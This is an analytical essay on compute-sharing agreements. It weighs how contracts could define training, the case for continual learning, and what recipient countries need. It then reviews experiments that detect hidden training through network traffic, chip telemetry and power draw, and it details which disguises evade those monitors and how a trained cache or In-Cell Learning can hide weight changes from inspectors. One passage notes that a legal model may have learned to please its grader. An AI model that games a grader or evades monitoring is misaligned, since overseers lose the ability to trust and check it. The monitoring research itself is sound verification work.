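A contract could define training as anything that changes the weights, anything that uses gradients, or anything that leaves a lasting improvement the recipient can copy to other instances of the model.

| Design | Changes the weights | Uses gradients | Leaves a lasting improvement that can be copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | No | No | Only if someone saves the prompt |
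| Text memory and retrieval | No | No | Yes |
| Saved cache | No | No | Yes |
| Trained cache | No, if only the original weights count | Yes | Yes |
| Test-time training with a reset | Yes, briefly | Yes | No |
| Titans-style memory | Yes, in the memory | Yes | Only if someone saves the memory |
| Self-written fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Periodic retraining | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Defining training as anything that changes the weights gives the oddest result for trained caches. Under that definition, the ministry could run backward passes for days to compress its schoolbooks into a cache without training anything, yet ten seconds of test-time training would breach the contract even if the ministry then restored the original weights. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues probably avoids this loophole, because it covers optimising an AI's parameters, and Eyuboglu and colleagues describe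 their cache as a small set of parameters.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that lets a running model learn while its published file stays the same. When developers round a model's weights to 4 bits, each code covers a range of exact values, and the method keeps training within those ranges. This is meant to preserve certification, since benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests all refer to the published file. An inspector who compared that file with the approved version would find no difference.

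If a clause defined training as anything that "uses gradients", a Titans-style model would count as training whenever it read a document, so the clause would forbid a recipient to run it at all. It would also cover researchers who compute gradients only to see which words influenced an answer. But it would not cover GEPA, which can improve a system considerably by searching for better instructions through trial and selection.

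The definition based on lasting improvement most closely matches a supplier's fear of proliferation, but it would prohibit notebooks. A text file with 300 corrected case endings improves the model, lasts, and is very easy to copy. The definition would also allow a recipient to use 10^23 FLOP on test-time training for one problem, delete the weights and keep the answer. Deleting the weights would do little to reassure the supplier if the answer explained how to break into a power grid.

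Combining the definitions works better than choosing one. A contract could count an operation as training if it optimises stored numbers, including caches and memories, that outlast the task. Writing to a text file would then count as inference, while training a cache that is kept would count as training. The contract could exempt changes that the system erases after each task, up to a fixed amount of computation. It would also have to classify methods by what they do rather than what they are called. For example, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any program by which a system modifies itself, which might mean rewriting a prompt or retraining the model.

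### A run with no end

Suppose a recipient trains a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on two billion tokens every five hours, roughly on Composer's schedule. With 37 billion active weights, each update takes

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^9 ≈ 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP,

less than a twentieth of the draft treaty's lowest limit. If each update counts as a separate run, the recipient never has to report anything. Added together, the updates pass 10^22 FLOP on the fifth day and the post-training cap of 10^23 after 47 days.

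No point in the process marks the end of the run. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) raises a similar question about versions, which is whether a model is new after a million interactions or after ten million. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that gains which add up to a large change may never trigger a new assessment if each step looks immaterial. The European phrase "prior to deployment" doesn't settle the matter either, because every Composer update comes after one deployment and before the next. The phrase could therefore cover all of the training or hardly any of it.

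A cumulative limit counts everything since the chips arrived. It would stop this recipient after 47 days, but it would also stop the ministry's much smaller nightly updates in their sixth year.

A rolling limit counts only the compute used in a recent period. The ministry's updates use about 1.75 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so an allowance of 2 × 10^22 over any 365 days would let them continue indefinitely. The period has to move forward each day. If it followed the calendar year, the recipient's 1,000 H100s could use up one allowance on 31 December and another on 1 January, in about 28 hours at 40 per cent of peak speed. Even with a moving period, the recipient could use the whole allowance in 14 hours. A daily maximum of 10^20 FLOP would prevent this without interfering with the ministry's updates.

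A recipient could still reach 10^23 FLOP in five years under the rolling limit. The supplier might accept this if a five-year-old model would be well behind the published ones. Otherwise, it could require new safety tests when total compute reached a set amount and allow the updates to resume if the model passed.

Both kinds of limit need a rule for copies. If 1,000 clinics each train their own adapter with 10^19 FLOP, no model has received much training, but together the clinics have used 10^22 FLOP. The total for each model is the better guide to what it can do. The total for a merged adapter should include the training compute of all its parts, as under the European rules. Otherwise, the clinics could split a large training run among themselves and combine the results.

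The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests limiting drift by requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that experts evaluated. A model that moved too far would need a new evaluation. Distance between weights would be a poor measure, since training 13 numbers can noticeably change a model's mathematics scores, and *In-Cell Learning* describes training that keeps every weight within its rounding range. Distance in behaviour would be more informative, but measuring it requires repeated testing, and a model that learns from use may also learn from the tests.

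### Should the contract allow it?

Those who would allow continual learning argue that frozen models will fall behind. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compares text memory to a line of students who each try the saxophone once and leave notes for the next. However long the line, no notes would let a beginner play well at the first attempt. If this is right, a ban on weight updates would make a recipient's chips steadily less useful than identical chips in other countries.

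Some experiments support this view. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of the situations it tests. On its three-step email tasks, fine-tuning raised an eight-billion-weight model's score from zero to 40 per cent, although the training examples came from a stronger agent, so this was partly distillation. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that updates an agent's weights while it works. On an adversarial task, these updates helped more with later scenarios than keeping the experience in the prompt did, and they caused less forgetting.

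The benefits extend beyond language models. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. The factory could not keep all its old sensor data for retraining. Continual learning reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with other methods. Models for such tasks are usually tiny compared with language models, but a ban on all weight changes would still forbid updating them.

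The opposing argument is that permission to update weights continuously is permission to train. Monitoring under the draft treaty begins by finding out whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. If every permitted service trains continuously, monitors will always find both, and a recipient can hide a forbidden training run among the permitted updates. The model would also change after the supplier approved it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that could, without anyone intending it, learn about attacks from legitimate security researchers and learn to refuse less often because users who object to a refusal usually have good reasons.

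Continual learning could also help a recipient advance quickly. Dwarkesh Podcast predicts that once deployment becomes part of training, a company with many users will improve its model faster and so attract more users. The podcast gives this as one reason to expect continual learning to matter commercially, but it would concern a supplier worried about proliferation, because the sessions that serve customers on the shared chips would also produce rollouts for training a better model.

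A ban on weight updates wouldn't keep the system's abilities fixed either. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that capability is moving into the deployment stage, where limits on training compute don't apply, and the agents in *Learning on the Job* improved without weight changes. A supplier can at least read a text memory and delete harmful entries. Removing something from the weights is much harder, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that nobody knows how to do it reliably.

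For language models, the case for a complete exemption looks weak at present. Text memories already provide part of the benefit, Composer's measured gains in quality are a few per cent, and SEAL still forgets. The ministry could collect a month of corrections, train on them within a fixed allowance, and have the new version tested before teachers use it. This would be less convenient, but the model would still learn almost as much grammar. The case for an exemption would be stronger if models that learned daily became much better at whole jobs than models that learned monthly, so the contract should set a date to review the question. Dwarkesh Podcast opposes fixing safety rules now, but favours monthly or quarterly inspections over a single check before deployment.

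## What recipients need to do with shared compute

In their 2025 Centre for the Governance of AI report on benefit sharing, Clare and colleagues give the fullest account of what recipients hope to gain. They distinguish between sharing development resources (computing power, data, skilled staff and know-how), sharing access to finished AI systems, and sharing money. An inference-only arrangement shares computing power, but recipients may use it only to run finished AI systems, which sharing access would also let them do.

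Clare and colleagues find computing power attractive to share partly because developers can use it to train a new model, fine-tune an existing one or run an application. A ban on training removes the first use and perhaps the second.

How much a recipient loses from a ban on training depends on why it wants compute. A government that wants faster growth or better health care may not mind who trained the model, but one that wants technological self-determination will. Clare and colleagues define this as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs, without undue outside control. Inference is enough for adopting AI but gives little practice in developing it. In Sub-Saharan Africa, where 37 per cent of people were online in 2023, electricity and internet connections may matter more than inference or training.

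### How much AI use involves fine-tuning

Most teams that build AI products seem to manage without training models themselves. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) were already serving real users. Fourteen teams used models exactly as the developers supplied them. Five used supervised fine-tuning, three of them only for certain clients, and one used a model trained with reinforcement learning.

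The teams told Pan and colleagues that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and that they have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changes. Two teams said the models already met their needs. The ministry would have the same maintenance problem, since an adapter fits only the model it was trained for.

The sample is a poor guide to what governments need. Most of the teams were in the Americas, and the researchers found them partly through their own professional networks. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, which a customer can fine-tune only if the developer offers the service. The teams probably worked mainly in languages that the models already handle well.

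The exceptions may be more relevant to a recipient. Of the four systems with strict response-time limits, three used fine-tuning. Another team fine-tuned a model for maintaining computer infrastructure because it had a high volume of work and already owned the chips. A country with a fixed fleet of 1,000 H100s is in a similar position. If fine-tuning lets a small model do the work of a large one, the same chips can serve many more people, so a ban on training also limits how much inference the country can provide.

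### Tutoring and public services

Estonia's school programme suggests that inference is enough to put an AI tutor in classrooms. According to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, the education ministry wanted a European chatbot and negotiated with the French developer Mistral, but found no product ready. It then turned to OpenAI and Google and had both sign agreements on how they would manage data. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that takes account of the local curriculum and teaching methods.

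Greece, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and the conference of Italian university rectors have joined the same OpenAI education programme. They receive access to existing models with localised tools. OpenAI reports that most governments want to adapt the best available AI rather than build a model from scratch, although it has a commercial interest in that answer. It is less clear how much the tutors help. OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford are studying learning outcomes among 20,000 students.

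A small language doesn't necessarily force a government to train a model. Estonian has only about a million native speakers, and Estonia uses closed models, but these are among the strongest in the world. A recipient of raw chips has to run models whose weights it can obtain, and these may be weaker in its language, so it may need to do more training than a country that buys access to closed models.

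### Languages that models know badly

The ministry should try better prompts before training anything. *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?* (Toukmaji and Flanigan, 2025) compared ways of adapting three models to five languages on seven tasks. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt, or translating the test material into English, tended to work much better than changing the weights. These methods could be enough for sorting citizens' letters. They are less promising for the ministry's textbooks, because the model has to write the language correctly as well as understand it.

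Prompting also helps little if the model barely knows the language. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) tests this in Basque with Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. Even with solved examples in the prompt, the original model averaged 27.4 per cent on multiple-choice tests where guessing would score 25.6. Continued pretraining on Basque and English raised the average to 34.1. Training on Basque alone gave only 28.8 in an ordinary run, but 34.8 when the researchers kept a running average of the weights during training. A recipient could therefore have achieved the gain under a rule that allowed training only on the national language. The improvement might be smaller for newer models, which start from a better position.

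Adapters give mixed results. *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (Srivastava, Dag and colleagues, 2026) reports 146 training runs across 200 languages. The adapters consistently made the model better at predicting translated text, especially in languages with little training data, but worse at reading comprehension. The same could happen to the ministry's model.

Recent national and regional projects therefore often change all the weights of an existing model. *LLiMba* (2026), which adapts a three-billion-weight model to Sardinian on a single chip, uses full fine-tuning to teach the model the language and compares adapters only later, when teaching it to follow instructions. The developers based that choice on the experiments by Biderman and colleagues. Others use adapters partly because they lack memory. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource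 Agglutinative Language* (2026), a study of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, fully fine-tuned only small models because the researchers' rented chip had 24 gigabytes of memory. Shared H100s would ease that constraint.

Thailand's project shows how large such training can get. ThaiLLM-8B is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with continued pretraining on 64 billion tokens of Thai. In *Typhoon-S*, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026) then fine-tuned it on 340,000 examples and distilled skills into it from a larger Qwen model. This second stage took about two days on eight H100s. The resulting model averaged 71.2 on tests originally written in Thai, compared with 66.7 for the standard Qwen3-8B. But it scored 33 on a programming test where the standard model scored 63, probably in part because two days of post-training couldn't match Alibaba's.

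Israel's *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) uses continued pretraining to adapt models of 1.7, 12 and 24 billion weights to Hebrew. Its developers started from existing models because repeating the training on trillions of tokens would be very expensive. Small languages also have too little text to train a model from scratch, according to *BYOL* (2026), a method for adding languages to existing models. Training the largest Hebrew model on as many tokens as ThaiLLM-8B would have taken about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just under the draft treaty's lowest limit. A serious language project on a somewhat larger model could therefore need approval.

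*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) taught its models Cantonese vocabulary and local knowledge through continued pretraining on less than a billion tokens, about as much text as the ministry has. It then transferred the ability to follow instructions by adding and subtracting the weights of existing models, which required no training. Teaching the models to reason in Cantonese went less well. The written reasoning of the larger model, which has 30 billion weights, shrank to a tenth of its former length. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the lost capability, and the final model's average score was within 1.2 points of its average before the reasoning training. A contract that permitted fine-tuning but banned reinforcement learning would have prohibited the step that repaired most of the damage from fine-tuning.

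### A Welsh adapter that also learned to use a computer

An adapter can still be useful when the starting model is strong. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes an adapter of width 16 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion weights that doesn't officially support Welsh. Training took 9 hours and 15 minutes on eight H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s but have more memory. The model's score rose from 54 to 72 per cent on a Welsh science test and from 56 to 61.25 per cent on a Welsh general knowledge test.

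The model got nine more answers right on the science test, which has only 50 questions, and 21 more on the knowledge test, which has 400. Drayson warns that results on tests this small may vary a lot, and that nobody has yet thoroughly reviewed the quality of the model's Welsh. The Welsh material came mainly from legislation, parliamentary debates and machine-translated conversations, so the model may be better at formal Welsh than at casual conversation.

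Only about 6 per cent of the 712 million training tokens came from the Welsh datasets, which also include some English. About 84 per cent came from records of a model carrying out tasks through a computer's command line. These records helped raise the model's score on a test of such tasks from 43.6 to 52.7 per cent.

Drayson is open about this, and presents the method as a template for any country that wants its own model. But a supplier that approved "a Welsh adapter" might not expect most of the training to be about operating computers. The run used at most 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP, the total if the chips worked at full speed throughout, so a limit on computation would not have revealed what the training was about. The supplier would have had to ask for a description of the data.

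### Law, medicine and private records

In a second experiment, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai measured separately how much a legal assistant gains from retrieval and from training. They tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 300 Thai law questions.

| Model and method | Correct answers, per cent |
|---|---|
| Qwen, without documents | 5.9 |
| Qwen, able to search and read legal texts | 46.1 |
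| Qwen with the same tools, after reinforcement learning | 78.0 |
| GPT-5 with comparable tools | 75.3 |

Access to the texts accounts for a little over half of the small model's improvement, and this part needs only inference. The rest took about a day of training on four H100s. The researchers changed all the weights, although the laboratory comparisons of adapters suggest that a small adapter might have done as well. The trained model's lead over GPT-5 is only about eight questions. Gpt-5-nano judged the answers both during training and in the test, so the trained model may have learned partly to write answers that gpt-5-nano rates highly.

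Even so, the result matters to a ministry of justice that wants its own system. It can't download GPT-5, but it could run the four-billion-weight model on one chip. After training, the small model performs roughly as well as a much larger one on this narrow task, with no sign of serious harm to its general abilities.

Besides avoiding training, retrieval makes private records easier to delete. A hospital can keep patients' files in a database, let the model read the relevant ones, and delete a file when the law requires it. If the hospital trains on the files instead, the adapter may memorise some of them, and nobody can reliably remove one patient's data from the weights. Pan and colleagues describe a system that helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals by following a fixed sequence of checks, apparently without fine-tuning. The developers' contract with the model provider forbids it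 to train on the medical records.

Some organisations can't send such data to an outside provider, and Pan and colleagues found that this was one reason for choosing an open model. Shared chips inside the hospital would help, because the records could stay there during inference. If the model still misread local medical abbreviations, an adapter trained on the same machines would probably be enough to fix this. The supplier's inspectors would then need a way to check the training without reading the records.

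### Weather, proteins and safety tests

Rules written for language models fit scientific models badly. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, has only about 37 million weights and can forecast ten days of global weather in under a minute on a single chip. Training it took about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips, which could have performed at most 2 × 10^22 FLOP in that time. A weather service needs only inference to use the published model, and modest fine-tuning to adjust it to local measurements. A rule that copied the treaty's lowest limit might require approval to train a new model of this kind from scratch, even though it could not write text or malicious code.

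Work with protein models requires a wider range of compute. A laboratory can use a published model to rank candidate enzymes through inference, then fine-tune it on a few thousand of its own measurements. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, used slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train the largest version of ESM3, a general protein model. The draft treaty would ban a training run of that size unless its exception for medicine applied. The exception would need safeguards, because a protein model can help with harmful biology as well as medicine, and a small amount of specialised training might be enough to make it dangerous.

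Safety testing is the clearest case where inference isn't enough. A ministry can check whether a school chatbot gives harmful answers by asking it questions. But to find out what a malicious user could turn the model into, testers have to fine-tune it, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects independent evaluators to need structured access to frontier models and perhaps the weights. An inference-only rule without an exception would stop a recipient's experts from running the tests that a list of permitted models depends on, although the supplier could run them instead.

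The table below gives the least training that seems sufficient for each need. The totals come from the earlier formulas or from the chips' peak speed, so some are upper limits.

| Need | What seems to be enough | Computation in an actual project |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring in a language the model knows well | Inference | No training by the recipient |
| Sorting or understanding text in a smaller language | Inference with examples or translation | No training by the recipient |
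| Writing a language the model knows badly | Full fine-tuning or continued pretraining, sometimes RL | Thai model: about 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Adding a language to a strong model | An adapter | Welsh model: at most 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Legal research | Inference with retrieval, plus short RL for better accuracy | Thai legal assistant: at most 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Work with private records | Inference with retrieval, perhaps an adapter trained on site | No published total |
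| Weather forecasting | Inference, plus fine-tuning on local data | GraphCast from scratch: at most 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Protein research | Inference, plus fine-tuning on laboratory data | ESM3 from scratch: about 10^24 FLOP |
| Testing how far an attacker could modify a model | Fine-tuning and RL | gpt-oss tests: at least about 10^23 FLOP |

The language and legal projects all use less than 10^22 FLOP. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the recipient's 1,000 H100s could complete the whole Thai project in about three hours. So most recipients would need to train only occasionally and could spend nearly all their computing time on inference.

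### Letting the supplier do the training

A supplier could forbid all training on the shared chips and offer to fine-tune models for the recipient on the supplier's own machines. Thinking Machines Lab sells such a service, called Tinker. According to VentureBeat, a customer writes the training procedure in Python and calls ready-made commands to run forward and backward passes or generate text. Thinking Machines' computers do the work, using adapters on open-weight models. In July 2026 the company released its own open-weight model, Inkling, and made it available for fine-tuning on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

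This would make enforcement much easier. The supplier would know which model the recipient was training, on what data and with how many FLOP, and any sign of training on the shared chips would be a breach. The ministry would lose little privacy, because its newspapers and schoolbooks are mostly public. But a hospital would have to send patients' records abroad, or remove so much identifying detail that the training might become less useful.

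The recipient would also depend on the supplier to keep the service running, and a supplier can withdraw it quickly. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* notice, the company closed its self-service fine-tuning platform on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. They can keep using their existing fine-tuned models only until OpenAI retires the underlying models, and it usually gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. A ministry that had put years of corrections into such a model would then have to start again elsewhere.

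A contract could reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to deliver the finished adapter, so that the recipient could run it on the shared chips with an open model. If the supplier later ended the service, the schools would keep the version they had, but they would still need someone else's permission to improve it. The supplier would also see what the recipient wanted to teach its model, which could be awkward for a sensitive subject such as history.

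### The dependence objection

Clare and colleagues warn that a leading AI state could promise benefits and later withdraw them, leaving a recipient that had planned around them worse off than before. They also say that a condition such as a ban on developing competing models could weaken a country's ability to build its own technology. There is a precedent in climate policy, where some transfers of green technology under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism came with restrictive intellectual-property clauses that made it harder for recipients to adapt the technology to local conditions.

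Recipients need skilled people as much as hardware. Clare and colleagues cite a report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there, and they argue that poorer countries need to offer attractive work as well as education. Researchers who want to train models might be more likely to leave a country whose largest cluster can be used only for inference.

Chips on the recipient's soil are harder to take back than cloud access, so an inference-only arrangement creates less dependence than a hosted service. But chips wear out or become obsolete, and MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty, expects that countries outside the agreement would gradually lose their stock of useful chips this way. A recipient inside the agreement would need the supplier's goodwill for each replacement.

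Defenders of the condition reply that the bargain exists to prevent the spread of frontier training. If joining MIRI's coalition gave countries the means to build frontier models, and not just access to shared computing clusters, it would create the problem the agreement was meant to solve. Belfield similarly proposes an international agency that would promote the sharing of benefits and monitor compliance, with only compliant countries allowed to import the most advanced chips. Clare and colleagues add that, in some models of competition, sharing technology can make the rivalry worse, because a country that has almost caught up may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

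This reply is persuasive for frontier pretraining, but it doesn't justify a ban on adapting existing models. The recipient's fleet would need about four and a half years to supply the 39.3 million H100-hours that Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 models. Pretraining the largest of them took roughly ten thousand times as much computation as the whole Thai project, assuming Meta's chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed. A country that is allowed to adapt a published model to its own language gains very little of what it would need to compete at the frontier.

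Suppliers and recipients have a real conflict over models of intermediate size. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai report that the developers of OLMo 3, an American model with fully published code and data, used 1,024 H100s for several months at a cost of $2.75 million. The recipient's cluster is almost exactly that size. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent of peak speed, the money would buy about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the draft treaty's limit. A country that wanted self-determination could reasonably ask to train a similar model, but a supplier worried about proliferation would have good reason to refuse.

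If the supplier permits adaptation but prohibits pretraining, the recipient still depends on the developers of the original models. The Thai, Hebrew, Welsh, Basque and Sardinian projects all started from models by Alibaba, Mistral, Nvidia or Meta. If these companies stopped publishing their weights, the recipient would have only old models to adapt. The supplier could offer to provide newer base models throughout the contract, which would be a small concession if it already considered them safe to publish.

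## Experiments on telling training apart from inference

A supplier that permits adaptation but forbids pretraining has to find out what the recipient's chips are doing. In case the supplier doesn't trust the recipient's logs, researchers have tried using the traffic between machines, the chips' own sensor readings, the electricity they draw, and whether an inspector can reproduce the chips' outputs. Most of this work dates from 2026, and the training experiments used at most eight real chips at a time.

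### Traffic between machines

Machines exchange far more data during large training runs than during inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a monitor based on this difference. They used two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100s, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100. An ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the machines, and a small program on each counted the bytes that machine sent and received.

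The training workloads were fine-tuning runs, across all four chips, of a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. The inference workloads were a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights answering questions, and other models generating images and five-second videos.

| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning across both machines | 2 to 3 GB per second |
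| Low-communication training (DiLoCo) | Occasional spikes of 150 to 200 MB per second |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB per second |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB per second |
| Text inference | About 10 kB per second |

Fine-tuning produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose limiting traffic to 1 MB per second, which is more than image generation produced and less than any of the training they tried produced.

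Most of the gap in network traffic between training and inference comes from gradients. To train faster, engineers give each machine different text to learn from. The machines then have to combine their gradients before updating the weights, so that their copies of the model stay identical. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, so a gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per number. If a machine sends and receives that much every ten seconds, its combined traffic averages about 270 gigabytes per second.

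A machine that only runs inference receives prompts and returns answers, at about two bytes per token. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that even 72 chips writing 10,000 tokens a second each would need only about 1.4 MB per second. That is slightly above their proposed limit, so a supplier would have to adjust the limit to the size of the machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their thresholds are specific to the models and cluster they tested.

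DiLoCo is a training method that reduces communication by having each machine train its own copy of the model for many steps, 500 in this experiment, before the machines average their changes. This cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still flagged the run because traffic during each exchange far exceeded 1 MB per second.

A hard cap would slow traffic, whereas an alarm only reports it. At 1 MB per second, 10 terabytes would take nearly four months to send and 100 gigabytes about 28 hours. The cap would therefore make ordinary training across machines unworkable but hinder DiLoCo much less. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that better distributed methods might eventually fit under the limit.

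The limit also slows some permitted work. Before a machine can run a 70-billion-weight model, it has to load about 140 gigabytes of weights, which would take 39 hours at 1 MB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest making an exception for rare bursts, or passing the weights through a server that the inspectors trust. A supplier could use the server to check that the recipient was loading a permitted model.

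They call their own version "trivially spoofable", because the monitor is software on machines that the recipient controls. Their models were also small enough to fit on one or two chips, while commercial services often spread a model over dozens. They did not test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or adapters, which have far fewer gradients to exchange. They say the limit may not work against either.

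Training inside a single machine is a bigger gap for the recipient in the example. The ministry's adapter fits on one chip, so training it would cause no traffic between machines. The second stage of the Thai project and the Welsh adapter each used eight chips, which usually share one server. One server with eight H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about five weeks to reach the draft treaty's lowest limit of 10^22 FLOP and a year to reach the post-training cap. A network limit could stop the recipient from using all 1,000 chips on one large run, but it would miss most of the language and legal projects that recipients have carried out.

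### The chip's own readings

A single chip's sensor readings can be used to classify its workload. Nvidia chips report their power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data transfers. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. The training runs included full-weight training of models with 7 to 70 billion weights and 42 runs with adapters. The other runs included language models, image generators, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining.

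They then fitted a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. Given 30 seconds of readings, it distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. When nobody had disguised the work, its accuracy was at least 99.4 per cent even on kinds of chip that were not in the data used to fit it.

The classifier can't identify training from how hard a chip is working. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 ways of running models on an H100 without training them, and in 101 of these the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic was in the range typical of training. Processing a long prompt, for example, looks much like the forward pass of a training step. The classifier therefore uses patterns over time, such as a regular cycle in the power draw.

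The classifier was 98 per cent accurate but could still raise many false alarms, because it wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the samples that contained no training. At that rate, if the recipient's 1,000 chips ran only inference, an inspector who checked every 30-second sample from each chip would get about 88,000 false alarms a day. To deal with fewer false alarms, the inspector could act only on repeated alarms from the same chip, or raise the threshold for an alarm and miss some training.

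Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. For each of 20 families of disguise, they tested a version of the classifier trained only on the other 19. On average, it caught 92.2 per cent of the disguised training. Disguised training on several chips was the easiest to catch, at 99.6 per cent or more, partly because communication between the chips leaves traces in each chip's readings.

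Adapter training was the hardest kind to detect. When the people disguising the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier, the new version detected 87.4 per cent of full-weight training but only 42.6 per cent of adapter training. An adapter changes so few weights that the update leaves little trace. Once the classifier was trained on examples of these disguises, it detected them all, but inspectors can't count on having examples of every disguise in advance.

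These results also assume that the recipient can't alter the readings. A cloud company that rents out chips can often ensure this, because its customers don't control the underlying system. A recipient that owns its data centre does control the system, so special hardware would have to protect the readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that such protections do not exist yet.

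In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried to monitor chip use without trusted readings. Their system sends a chip timed tasks, such as puzzles or large matrix multiplications, and measures how long the answers take. If the chip is busy with something else, the answers tend to arrive late. Another test checks whether data is in the chip's own memory. The paper presents the results as rough indications of use, not proof, and doesn't offer them as a way to recognise training. In an inference-only arrangement, the supplier already expects the chips to be busy, so confirming that they are does little to show whether they are being used for training.

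### Electricity measured from outside

An inspector can measure a chip's electricity supply instead of relying on the chip's own readings. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 other kinds of workload. They recorded each model during inference, full fine-tuning and adapter training.

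One classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. It recognised training mainly by the step that updates the weights. During that step, the chip moves numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so its power draw dips.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways and tested a classifier on each disguise after fitting it to the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent when adapter training was mixed with inference. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary full fine-tuning.

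*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a monitor to detect undeclared work rather than training. The recipient declares what a chip will run, and inspectors record the chip's supply current while it does that work. The monitor then flags any current that looks different from the recording, so it needs no examples of forbidden training.

On one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recordings that contained training, including training of adapters. Kimpson also hid 188 short episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among periods of inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the model had only 168 million weights, and Kimpson did not test the disguised adapter training that was hardest to detect in earlier studies.

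An alarm from this monitor doesn't show that anyone trained a model, because other kinds of undeclared computing set it off almost constantly. Permitted work can also set it off. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the declared recordings, the monitor flagged all the prompt reading. A recipient with many models and uneven demand would have much more to declare, and nobody has tested how well the method works in that case.

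The method may also suit a total ban on training better than a rule that permits some. Kimpson found that if the recordings of declared work contained training, the monitor could stop flagging other full fine-tuning runs. Kimpson treats including training in the recordings as tampering by the recipient. But if the contract permitted the ministry's nightly updates, the inspectors themselves would have to include it, and the monitor might then fail to flag a forbidden run that looked similar.

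Classifiers don't always transfer well between laboratories. Gargiulo and Kulp published a version of their classifier trained on examples of the disguised training. When Kimpson applied it to the recordings of the small model, it detected the training that ran alongside inference but also labelled all the prompt reading as training. A version trained without disguised examples labelled only 2.4 per cent of the prompt reading as training, but it missed one of the hidden runs completely.

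A power meter for a whole building is easier to install than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange gradients about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports that a detector that looks for this pattern caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs in five-minute samples, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. The most effective disguise evaded the detector in 13 per cent of day-long runs. In a small training experiment, that disguise increased the computation needed for the same result by 93 per cent.

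However, the data-centre power traces were all simulated. Measurements on a single A100 also suggest that the method would miss small jobs. The chip had no others to wait for, so the rhythm changed its power draw by only about 0.4 per cent. A building's meter would probably not show the ministry's adapter training.

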